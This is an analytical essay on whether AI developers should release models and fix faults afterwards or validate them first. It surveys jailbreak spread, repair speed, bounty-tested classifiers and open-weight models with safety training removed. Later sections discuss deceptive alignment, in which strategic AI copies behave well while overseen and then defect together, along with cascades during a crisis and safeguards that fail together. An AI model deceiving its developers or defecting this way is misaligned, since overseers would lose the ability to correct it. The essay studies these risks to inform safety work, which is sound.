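These criticisms are about how much time a wait adds before AI becomes much more powerful. A wait can also reveal faults, and the chance of that depends on its length in a different way. Suppose close monitoring of a new model takes 30 days on average to reveal a serious fault. The chance of finding the fault during the wait would then be 37 per cent for a 14-day wait, 86 per cent for 60 days and 95 per cent for 90. The longer wait in Amodei's proposal therefore also seems much better for finding faults than the one Anthropic has adopted, provided that people use and watch the model during the wait.

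Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow. Amodei does want the government to be able to block releases and internal training. Lifland supports this but expects disputes over almost every decision, because the science of risk assessment is still weak. Lifland would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for a company racing towards superintelligence.

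### What tests, monitoring and users each found

| Model | Before wider release | In use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Favourable tests and user ratings, but some testers uneasy | Flattery, clear within three days |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Existing tests missed the failures | Monitored use by staff revealed them |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Strong hacking ability, so Anthropic limited access | Partners found over 10,000 serious flaws in software |
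| Claude Fable 5 | No universal jailbreak in thousands of hours | A reported bypass within three days |

The tests worked best on dangers the developer had already thought of. Anthropic knew to look for hacking ability and found it before anyone outside had the model. OpenAI had no release test for flattery and no test that resembled a session lasting days.

Automated monitoring depended on choosing the right thing to measure. The A/B test measured user approval, so it recorded a fault as a success. The monitor for long sessions did better, but OpenAI built it only after people had seen the failures and worked out what a bad session looked like. Users noticed that GPT-4o had changed without first having to define the fault. But they are much less likely to report a model that helps them do something harmful, which is why Anthropic relied on hired attackers and classifiers for Fable 5.

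People found the first signs of trouble in both of OpenAI's cases, and in the GPT-4o case the company set their warning aside before release. Anthropic has since given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access similar to an employee's. Such evaluators might also have been unsure what to make of a model that felt slightly off, but they would have had less reason to want it released.

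## How jailbreaks spread and how fast they are repaired

A user annoyed by flattery may complain to the developer, but a user who finds a jailbreak has reasons to keep quiet or tell only friends. The jailbreak will usually work for the friends too, because every session of a hosted chatbot runs the same weights behind the same filters. It may not work every time, though. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reran attacks that had succeeded once. On models from Anthropic and OpenAI, at least half succeeded again. If each attempt has an even chance of working, a user who tries four times has a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

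Once someone publishes a jailbreak, other people can use it to trigger the same failure in other copies of the model. Many jailbreaks are also universal, meaning that users can attach them to almost any harmful request, so people with very different aims can use the same one. A blackout can affect every copy in the same minute, but people come across a published jailbreak over days or weeks and decide for themselves whether to try it, which gives the developer some time to respond.

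### Counting jailbreaks in the wild

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the largest early count, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets. Of the 803 accounts that posted them, nearly four in five posted only once. Another 28 kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days.

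Shen and colleagues grouped the prompts by wording into 131 families. About nine in ten families were small, shared by an average of two accounts over 42 days. The 11 largest were shared by an average of 24 accounts over 208 days, probably because users pass on prompts that work and write new versions of them. These durations measure how long people kept posting versions of a prompt, which may be longer or shorter than the time any one version worked. Still, five prompts succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days.

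Jailbreak prompts typically appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites 23 days later on average. One family of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to spread to Reddit. Its users had asked each other not to post it publicly, to avoid detection. A developer who watched only the public sites would have learned of it more than three months late.

Models have changed a lot since 2023, and later measurements are harder to interpret. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) finds that jailbreaks in real conversations are not growing more complex, and cites this as evidence that safeguards are improving. That inference seems weak, because users would also have no reason to write more complex prompts if simple ones still worked.

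Many attacks can circulate without doing much harm. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material an AI agent will read, such as a web page. The injections it found on live pages worked in only 0.6 to 4.2 per cent of trials, depending on the type of model.

Some jailbreaks may still last for months. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports a security researcher's claim that a jailbreak of Anthropic's chatbots he or she described in July still worked in December, and that the company had not replied. If this one person's account is right, the jailbreak went unfixed for more than four months after it was described.

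### From one model to another

Jailbreaks written for ChatGPT in 2023 often worked on other developers' models. In the Shen study, the most effective prompts succeeded 91 to 97 per cent of the time on four such models, although one of the four answered 86 per cent of the forbidden questions without any jailbreak.

In a public contest in spring 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, using both direct requests and prompt injections. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and all 22 models broke every type of rule at least once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that models from the same developer had similar weaknesses, and warns of "correlated failures across different AI systems".

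Dziemian and colleagues ran the later contest, which dealt only with prompt injections. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of weaknesses.

The organisers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time. Attacks that had broken one of the weakest models, Qwen3 VL, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5, though they often worked on other weak models. A jailbreak of the most robust model therefore gives every developer reason for concern, but a jailbreak of a weak model is little evidence that the strongest is vulnerable. Participants could adapt an attack from one model to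 the next, which may have inflated the transfer rates. But one person's template, in 63 slightly different versions, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied why attacks carry over between models that different companies trained. They tested 10,329 jailbreak attempts on 20 open models and collected ten responses from each model to each attempt. They scored a jailbreak's strength by how harmful and useful the responses were on average. To measure how similar two models were, they checked whether both models' internal representations placed the same prompts close together, using 10,000 harmless prompts.

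Angell and colleagues found that a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another, and did so better when the models were more alike. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text, which similar models share, just as they share many errors on ordinary questions. When they made one model more like another, jailbreaks transferred between the two more often, so similarity seems to be a cause of the transfer. However, they tested models from only three families. If their explanation is right, a company that switches to a similar model after a jailbreak may gain little protection.

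### Blocking a prompt and removing the weakness

OpenAI's repairs in 2023 show how a jailbreak can stop working while the weakness behind it remains. Shen and colleagues tried the main jailbreak prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 69 per cent for the March version, 67 per cent for the June version and 10 per cent for the November version.

The November version seems to have recognised the prompts themselves. It refused even to add one and one when the request came with an old jailbreak. When Shen and colleagues asked the forbidden questions directly, each of the three versions answered about 41 per cent of them (many were fairly mild, such as requests for legal or financial advice). The November version was therefore much less likely to answer a question with a well-known jailbreak attached than one asked directly.

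Light rewording undid much of the repair, raising the average success rate to as much as 39 per cent and the best prompt's rate from 48 to 86 per cent. Blocking a known prompt still helps somewhat, because most people who copy a jailbreak from a website probably won't rewrite it. It helps much less against the 28 persistent accounts, whose owners were already rewriting prompts.

Removing the weakness usually means retraining the model, which is slow and expensive. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, note that the safety training of models in use is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. A separate classifier that screens requests is much quicker to retrain, but it also goes out of date. Using data from 2023, the researchers trained a detector on the first month's jailbreaks and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent over nine months.

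Piet and colleagues retrained a detector every week on its own past judgements, without any new human labels, and it missed 0.3 per cent of jailbreaks instead of 4 per cent. This works only while jailbreaks change gradually. The detector will label a completely new kind as harmless and then be trained on that mistake. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it, so the miss rate against determined attackers is probably higher.

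### Learning from a single example

Deploy-and-fix would work much better against jailbreaks if seeing one attack were enough to stop its whole class. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this with six types of jailbreak and three language models, each behind a classifier that screened requests. They took one successful example of each type, had another language model write up to 1,000 variations on it, and retrained the classifier on these and harmless requests.

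The retrained classifier cut the success rate of the same types of jailbreak by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified versions it had not been trained on by a factor of more than 15. Without the extra examples, about 12 per cent of attacks succeeded on average, compared with 1.3 per cent with the full set. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

The researchers produced the modified versions themselves, and real attackers who know how the defence works might find better ones. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer would recognise a successful jailbreak by reviewing the model's answers. In practice this may be the slowest step, especially if users share the jailbreak privately.

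Later systems make such updates routine. In tests, the *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) filter took a median of two training steps to reach its best defence against a new attack, compared with four for a standard filter, and forgot little of its earlier training. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a commercial filter that was retrained six times as its operators confirmed new failures. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for newly published jailbreaks on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly. If jailbreaks appear at random times, a weekly search adds an average of three and a half days to the response time, and a monthly search adds about 15.

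### Bounties for breaking the filter

Developers can also pay people to find jailbreaks before somebody publishes them. Anthropic has done this for several generations of its classifiers meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The original design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), screened requests and answers separately. Testers exploited this separation to get past it, so the next generation judged each answer together with its request.

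*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, which first checks the model's internal activity, using very little compute. This check sends about 5.5 per cent of conversations to a slower classifier, and the two scores together decide the outcome. The combination beat a pair of ordinary classifiers, apparently because its two parts made less similar mistakes.

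Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. The table counts the attacks that succeeded on more than five of them.

| Classifier system | Serious flaws found | Attempts | Flaws per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| Answer judged together with request | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| The same, in two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |
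| Latest version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 |

The trend is encouraging but rests on small numbers. If the latest version had been no better than the first system in the table, testers would still have had about a 12 per cent chance of finding at most one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts. They spent about 1,736 hours on the latest version and found no universal jailbreak, defined here as one that gets the system to answer all eight questions in reasonable detail.

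The result also depends on who is testing. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. Anthropic's pause in November over its misuse classifiers suggests it doesn't regard the problem as solved.

Strict filters also affect ordinary users. In a trial that recorded the filter's decisions on real traffic without enforcing them, the latest version would have refused 0.05 per cent of requests, compared with 0.38 per cent for the original design. At 100 million requests a day, that is 50,000 refusals instead of 380,000, and most of the refused requests would presumably be harmless.

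A filter doesn't have to catch everything, because a jailbreak must also get past the model's own safety training (*SoK*, 2025). If the filter missed 5 per cent of attacks, the safety training failed to stop 20 per cent, and the two failed independently, only 1 per cent would succeed. But attackers look for prompts that defeat both, so the failures may not be independent.

### Misuse before the repair

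How much harm a jailbreak does before the developer blocks it depends on how fast people reuse it and how long the repair takes. Suppose people misuse a newly posted jailbreak m times a day at first, and that this rate grows by a constant proportion g a day. If the response time is τ days, the total before the repair is

m(e^(gτ) − 1) / g.

If the rate stays constant, the total is simply mτ. With ten misuses a day at the start, the totals are as follows:

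| How reuse changes | Repair after 1 day | After 7 days | After 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 10 | 70 | 140 |
| Doubles every week | 11 | 101 | 303 |
| Doubles every two days | 12 | 298 | 3,664 |

Cutting the response time from 14 days to seven halves the misuse if reuse is constant, but prevents 92 per cent of it if reuse doubles every two days. Growth can't continue at that pace for long, because only so many people are interested in a jailbreak. But a quick repair helps most during this early growth, and a jailbreak that has just reached a popular website may be at that stage.

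A partial repair helps for less time than the initial drop in misuse suggests. In the fastest case, people misuse the jailbreak about 113 times a day by the end of the first week. Suppose the developer then cuts this 15-fold, roughly the improvement Peng and colleagues measured on modified attacks, to between seven and eight times a day. If people share the versions that still work and reuse again doubles every two days, misuse returns to 113 times a day in about eight days. The developer therefore has to keep making repairs or fix the underlying weakness.

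### Weights that nobody can recall

This calculation applies only to hosted models, where the developer can add a filter or replace the model for everyone at once. When a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model on their own computers without the developer's filters and retrain it to remove its refusals. The developer may release a safer version later, but nobody has to install it, so the response time for the old version has no upper limit.

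10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) measured the spread of models whose makers had deliberately removed the safety training. Between January 2024 and March 2026 it found 3,471 of these models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and 8,164 compressed copies that are easier to run on ordinary computers. Three accounts published 52 per cent of those copies. Late in 2025, new software automated the removal, and the number of new models without safety training rose from about 89 a month to 338.

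Taking down an original does not remove copies under other accounts or on other sites. One account that had published 936 of the compressed copies is no longer on Hugging Face, but its removal does not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications that used or recommended such models, and an AI classifier classed 25 per cent of them as explicitly malicious. The rest could have both harmless and harmful uses. These counts show that the models are easy to get, but they don't measure how often people have done serious harm with them.

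Open models also affect the safety of closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may use an open model to find flaws in similar closed models, where the closed models' developers can't monitor them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open models lag behind the best closed ones by only several months and "spread irreversibly on the web". Even a perfect filter on a closed model may therefore delay the misuse of its abilities by less than a year.

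The Singapore document also lists benefits of open weights, including safety research and less concentrated power. Many models carry little risk, and publishing those may well be worthwhile. But developers can't withdraw weights after release, so they have to find out beforehand whether a model could do serious harm. The document recommends testing open models after deliberately retraining them for harm, as an attacker would. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes another precaution, which is to filter harmful topics out of the training data. This seems to prevent misuse more robustly than adding refusals later. Overall, the report considers the methods for making open models safer immature.

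### Rude text and mass-casualty weapons

Suppose a developer blocks a jailbreak after a week, and people have used it 298 times by then, as in the fastest case above. If they used it to make a chatbot swear, the result is 298 rude answers, most of which the users wanted. The developer can use those answers to improve its filter, and the drawbacks of waiting for perfect safeguards would have far outweighed the benefits.

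Suppose the jailbreak provides help with a biological weapon, and one misuse in 100,000 leads to an attack that kills 10,000 people. Each misuse then causes 0.1 deaths on average, so 298 misuses cause about 30. If the developer had responded within a day, the expected toll would still have been 1.2 deaths for this one jailbreak. The first misuse could also be the one that leads to the attack, in which case even a fast repair would come too late.

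Peng and colleagues make the same distinction. They expect rapid response to work when single failures do little harm, but say it may be inadequate when one answer could do great harm. They add that much depends on whether a misuser needs long, repeated help. A repair after seven days might interrupt a weapon project that needed weeks of conversation with a jailbroken model, but it would not interrupt one that needed only a few answers.

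Some jailbreaks make a model less capable, which offers a little protection. Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent under one attack that Cunningham and colleagues tried, and to 49 per cent under another. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers, and found that the models kept their capabilities. Developers therefore shouldn't count on a jailbroken model being too impaired to help.

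A developer can use both strategies in the same chatbot. It can fix most jailbreaks after release, but delay the release until it has strong evidence that the filters work on the few subjects where one answer could contribute to mass deaths. Anthropic's weapons classifiers roughly follow this pattern. This is easier with a hosted model, because the developer can tighten the filter for one subject without changing the rest.

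## The argument over failures that give no usable warning

Some dangers are recognised before release, as when a developer holds back a chatbot until its filters work on questions about weapons. The dispute over deploy-and-fix for more powerful AI is mostly about dangers that nobody recognises in advance, or that show no sign until repair is impossible. No AI system has yet caused a loss of that kind, so both sides rely heavily on analogies and thought experiments.

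### Five premises

The case for deploy-and-fix needs all of the following to be true:

1. Failures appear in use, where somebody can notice them.
2. They appear while they are still small.
3. The repair reaches every copy in time.
4. The repair removes the cause as well as the symptom.
5. What the developer learns carries over to the next, more capable system.

OpenAI relies most on lessons from one model carrying over to the next. It once expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, to arrive as a single sudden change. On that view, developers could only practise for that moment, and OpenAI treated its early systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to justify, initially withholding its model GPT-2, for example. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, with developers learning from each how to make the next one safe,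 so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". But it calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model became too risky to release, OpenAI might instead release tools the model had developed.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that AI's risks are too hard to establish before deployment, so governments should concentrate on resilience, which means preparing to limit harm from failures nobody predicted. Their proposals include early warning systems, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences around likely targets. For example, a model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is planning a sales campaign or a fraud, but an email filter can still catch the fraud.

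Narayanan and Kapoor also expect failures to appear while they are small, because organisations usually trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well on less important ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before putting it in charge of a factory. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop partly because safety concerns limited how far each round of testing could go beyond the last.

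This argument is more convincing for the first adoption of a system than for later updates. A hospital might spend a year testing an AI system before relying on it, then receive a new version overnight. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o more flattering reached all of ChatGPT's users in about a day, and many of them already trusted the chatbot from using earlier versions.

### Repairs that hide the fault

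In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) agrees that trial and error works in most fields. Wentworth thinks humanity will probably survive if it works for AI, and therefore wants safety researchers to concentrate on the cases where it doesn't. In one example, a software company pays its developers to reduce the number of error messages on a manager's dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so customers still have the same problems but the manager no longer sees them.

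Wentworth thinks that training a model on people's ratings of its answers has a similar effect. The training rewards answers that look good, so it removes some faults and favours others that people tend to overlook. This can happen with quite weak models and without any intention to deceive.

Suppose a model has 100 faults, of which reviewers can see 80. Training removes 54 of those 80 and changes another 18 into a less noticeable form that reviewers miss. The model now has 46 faults, a reduction of 54 per cent, but reviewers see only eight and conclude that the reduction is 90 per cent. The share of faults they can't see has risen from 20 to 83 per cent.

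Critics object that Wentworth sets up a false choice between trial and error that works and trial and error that fails. They argue that most methods repair some faults and hide others, and that survival may depend on whether the total number of faults falls below some threshold. In the example, having 46 faults is still better than having 100. Wentworth replied that companies will fix the faults their customers notice anyway, so extra research on the same methods would matter only in a narrow range of cases.

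That reply is about what safety researchers should work on. A developer deciding whether to release a model has a different problem, because it will judge the remaining danger by the faults it can see. The critics seem right that training on ratings can make a model safer overall. But such training can also make the developer's confidence grow faster than the model's safety, and an overconfident developer will release the model too widely.

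### Harms that come late or go unrecognised

Some dangers don't appear in tests because nobody knows what to look for. Wentworth imagines someone asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. The design works perfectly, and the person shares the plans online without ever asking whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. The AI could have answered that question, but nothing in the generator's normal operation would prompt anyone to ask it.

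Asking the AI to list the dangers helps only if people can judge its answer. Wentworth compares them to a medieval lord watching a stranger make gunpowder. If one adviser warns that the powder will explode and another promises that the stranger's ritual will let him see distant places, the lord doesn't know enough to tell who is right. He could test the powder, but the test might kill him.

Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol. It made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test of an engine would not have revealed the damage to people's health, which took decades of wide use to become clear. The analogy is imperfect because lead was already a known poison, so people had some reason to worry from the start. But it illustrates a limit on learning from many copies. A larger fleet shortens the wait for failures that strike at random, but not for harms that appear after a fixed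 delay. If a harm takes 20 years of exposure to appear, a trial with a thousand users and a release to a billion will both reveal it after 20 years, and the release will have exposed a million times as many people.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slow failure of this sort, in which AI becomes very good at achieving whatever people can measure. Trial and error can show which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing her would bring about the society he wants. A police force that used AI to reduce complaints might end up suppressing them. People would notice some of these problems and choose better measures. But as AI ran more of society, they would increasingly rely on the same systems to learn how things were going, and they might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

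The resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor propose could help here. They include protecting the free press and requiring companies to report failures, both of which would give people information that doesn't come from the AI. But this information helps only if people can still act on it. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. If AI replaces much of that work, people may lose the leverage to insist on a repair.

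### Why a strategic system is different

A robotaxi that can't recognise a closed lane will drive into one whether or not anyone is watching, but a strategic system chooses its behaviour according to the likely consequences. If it has a goal its developer would not accept, even one that involves no hostility to people, it has a reason to behave well while the developer can retrain it or switch it off, and to stop once the developer can't. Researchers call this deceptive alignment.

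Exact copies of such a system would have the same goal and reason about it in the same way. They could all behave well for months and then all misbehave when the same opportunity arose, perhaps without communicating. This common trigger would be worse than a blackout, which happens at random and may come when the developer can cope. Strategic copies would wait until the developer couldn't cope, and enough of them might then act together to cross the threshold for an unrecoverable loss.

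Good behaviour in use is therefore very weak evidence about a strategic system. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model is deceptive. An honest model and a perfect deceiver would both complete a year of service without incident, so the developer's estimate should still be 10 per cent after that year. By contrast, if the developer feared an ordinary defect that made each copy fail once in 1,000 days, running 10,000 copies could rule it out within a day.

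Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argues that the similarity will extend well beyond one company's copies. Since few organisations can afford to train an advanced model, most will use somebody else's. Those that train their own will probably imitate a method that has already worked, because a failed attempt is expensive. Developers will also use each generation of AI to help build the next. Hubinger concludes that advanced AIs will probably be aligned or misaligned together. If they are misaligned, no trustworthy AI will exist to expose them, and the first sign of deception might be a simultaneous defection that nobody could reverse.

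Critics object that similar training methods may not produce similar goals, because companies give their models further training on different data for different jobs. Hubinger thinks this further training mostly directs a general system to a particular task without changing its underlying goals. Critics also note that people are very similar and still fail to cooperate. Even identical copies could conflict if each wanted resources for itself. The experiments on shared errors give Hubinger's view some support, but a shared mistake on an exam question is weak evidence of shared goals.

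A more serious objection is that an AI might start to deceive people before it is good at hiding it, and be caught. Another might deceive a chief executive to get a company's money, long before it could hope to gain anything larger. Hubinger expects developers to find clumsy deceivers during training and not release them. Part of this disagreement is over what counts as a warning. Some people mean a laboratory result that convinces experts, and others mean an accident serious enough to convince everyone else. Laboratory results seem much more likely, but AI companies could ignore them more easily.

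Running many copies also gives a deceiver more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each copy has a one-in-ten-million chance per day of accidentally revealing its goal. With 10,000 copies, the chance of at least one slip in a year is about 31 per cent. With a million copies, there would be a slip every ten days on average. A wide release would then be quite informative, provided somebody recognised the slip before the copies had their opportunity. The developer would also have to respond well, because merely training the model not to make that slip again could produce a better deceiver.

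Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important but ordinary engineering problem, and say that developers can look for signs of it by examining a model's internals and using other AI. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled the question. But the economists' work on option value implies that if research can settle the question, that is also a reason to postpone irreversible steps until it has.

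### A cascade during a crisis

Christiano describes a second, more sudden failure, which casts doubt on the assumption that repairs arrive in time. Training tries out a huge number of possible behaviours, and some that survive may be ways of gaining influence, as happens under competition in economies and ecosystems. Early on, this causes visible failures. For instance, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. Developers repair these failures and learn to prevent somewhat larger ones.

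In this scenario, society hands more work to AI until it could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack then causes some systems to fail, which puts the others in conditions they have never encountered, and more of them fail. People need the remaining systems too badly to switch them off, and after the crisis they may be unable to take back control.

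Successful repairs add to the danger in this scenario because each one gives people a reason to rely more on AI. The cascade also resembles smaller accidents. The San Francisco blackout produced more requests than Waymo's staff could answer, and Cloudflare's outages disabled some of the tools its engineers needed for the repair. In both cases, people outside the failing system could still step in, but a city could not count on that if its power grid, hospitals and emergency services all depended on similar AI.

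Ordinary faults could also start such a cascade, but society would have a better chance of recovering because engineers could restore older systems one at a time, as they do after a large power cut. Strategic systems would have reasons to prevent that restoration, so a cascade they started might end very differently.

Christiano was describing how failure might happen, not predicting it, and wrote in a comment on the essay that the median outcome was for people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, doubted that a half-controlled world would last long, because people who still had fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and reverse most of the damage. That seems plausible, but it depends on some of the AI being trustworthy when the crisis comes, which Hubinger's argument gives a reason to doubt.

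### The first critical try

Some researchers argue that even if AI improves gradually and developers test every version, AI systems will eventually become able to take control from humans, and developers can't fully test that situation in advance. Developers can learn from failures that happen before then, but a later failure may leave nobody able to fix it. It doesn't matter much whether the transition takes a day or a decade, because the first systems able to take control must already be safe enough not to do so.

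All engineers have to generalise from tests to real use. A carmaker can do this confidently because the cars it sells are nearly identical to the ones it crashed and are used in similar surroundings. One participant in the debate compares powerful AI to a satellite with separate software for testing and for launch, whose engineers are allowed to run only the test software on the ground. The AI case could be worse, because the system itself might work out whether it was being tested or used for real.

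One version of the argument supposes that 24 things change at the critical step. Developers have seen early signs of 12 of them and have predicted another 6. The last 6 surprise them, and a third of their safety methods then fail. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a team could handle most of the problems well and still fail.

Critics reply that anyone can make a project look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps. If 24 changes each had an independent 95 per cent chance of going well, the chance of all 24 going well would be only 29 per cent. Raising that to 90 per cent would require a 99.6 per cent chance for each change. But the steps may not be independent. An image generator has to learn what hands, birds and pleasing colours look like, and someone who treated these as independent steps would have wrongly predicted that no such program could work.

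Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one takes account of how the earlier steps went. The disagreement is therefore over how many important things change at once, and whether a developer that has handled some of them is likely to handle the rest. Machine learning does not usually produce dozens of abrupt changes together. But several familiar conditions could change within a short time if one generation of AI does much of the work of designing the next while gaining new abilities and new access to the outside world.

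The argument is also easy to overstate. Even if researchers must succeed on the first critical try, they can still learn from experiments beforehand. They can train small models with deliberate faults and check whether their methods find those faults. They can also study deception in systems too weak to do much damage. Several people who accept that there will be a first critical try think these experiments can teach a great deal.

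The harder problem may be getting developers to act on what they learn. Builders have to change their design after a bridge collapses, but a company can go on to train its next model despite a worrying laboratory result. Boeing, for instance, had a warning of this kind from a simulator test years before the 737 MAX crashes.

### Could very careful trial and error succeed?

Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, examines Wentworth's argument by imagining a developer that does nearly everything right. Its AI, Yunna, is roughly equivalent to a thousand very clever people working together at high speed. The developer has trained Yunna to be corrigible, that is, to accept correction and shutdown and to report its own faults. Staff can read its reasoning, inspect its internals and limit how many copies run. They also set traps for it. The training data contains mistakes, so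 Yunna is only approximately corrigible at first, and the developer hopes to improve it step by step.

Harms considers this plan reckless and likely to fail. Wentworth goes further and is sure that it would. Harms sees three main dangers and puts rough numbers on them: a 25 per cent chance that a sudden jump in ability ruins the project, 50 per cent for deception or hidden problems, and 70 per cent for confusion about what corrigibility really is. The chance of avoiding all three is then

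0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11,

or about 11 per cent. Harms offers this as thinking aloud, and the figures have no data behind them. The multiplication also assumes that the dangers are independent. If the same badly run projects would succumb to all three, the chance of success could be as high as 30 per cent. Correlation helps in this case because a project has to avoid every danger.

Much of the disagreement is about what behaviour can reveal about a mind. Harms compares Yunna to a student who keeps passing harder algebra tests. A teacher can't see the student's thoughts, but can at some point reasonably conclude that the student knows algebra. In the comments on Harms's essay, Wentworth replies that training can reward an AI for sounding as if it had searched its own mind for faults, but not for actually having done so. Wentworth adds that people who measure an easy substitute for something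 are often so wrong about how the two are related that they would do better to ignore the result.

That advice seems too strong as a general rule. Traffic citations were a crude but useful measure of how often Waymo's cars passed school buses, partly because the cars weren't trained to avoid citations in particular. The advice is more persuasive when training has rewarded a system for doing well on the measure its developer relies on.

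### Do the safeguards fail together?

Developers rarely rely on a single safety method. OpenAI, for example, combines several kinds of training with monitoring and security, so that all of them would have to fail before an accident happened. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) examines when this works. Suppose a developer has ten safeguards, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing, and any one of them is enough to prevent a disaster. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but if they always fail together it is 10 per cent, the same as with one safeguard.

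The truth is probably somewhere between these two cases, but even a little overlap in how safeguards fail can greatly raise the risk. If there is a 1 per cent chance of some condition that defeats all ten safeguards, the overall chance of disaster is at least 1 per cent, which is 100 million times what it would be if they failed independently. Adding an eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would not reduce this risk, but adding one without it could, even if that safeguard were much less reliable. Dung and Mai therefore want researchers to favour methods that fail in different circumstances from the rest.

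They compare seven methods for aligning AI against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the methods fit easily into how companies train models today: learning from human ratings, learning from an AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. These methods are all vulnerable to very large or sudden gains in ability, to deception that emerges early in training, and to narrow retraining that causes bad behaviour in many other areas. All three also depend on answers being easier to check than to produce.

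Six of the seven methods, including those three, share another weakness, which is that a model may behave well in the situations it was trained on and dangerously in new ones. If so, lessons from one system will not carry over to the next, and combining several of these methods may not help. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but not pursue goals of its own. It would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would be tempted not to use it.

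Dung and Mai see promise in combining two other methods. The first is debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, which might expose a deceptive AI. The second identifies concepts such as honesty inside a model and adjusts them directly. In their analysis, the only weakness the two methods share is that both may fail in new situations.

The paper's comparison rests on reasoning, not experiments, and is presented as exploratory. It records whether a condition could defeat a method, but not how likely that is, so it can't show how strongly the methods' failures are correlated. Some entries are also doubtful. For example, the table lists iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into parts for AIs to solve, as having no problem with deception or collusion, while the text says it may be prone to both. The paper is more convincing about the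 overlap among today's standard methods than about which alternatives are best.

### Why validate-first has the same problem

Withholding release does not solve the problem of a system that strategically deceives its developer. The developer is still in control during testing, so the system has the same reason to behave well in a month of tests as in a month of monitored use. Models can already often tell tests from use, but a cautious deceiver wouldn't need to, because it could behave well whenever it was unsure. Doubling the length of the tests would mostly produce more evidence about how the system behaves when it has no real opportunity to act against the developer.

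Even an ordinary fault can pass validation. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had found first.

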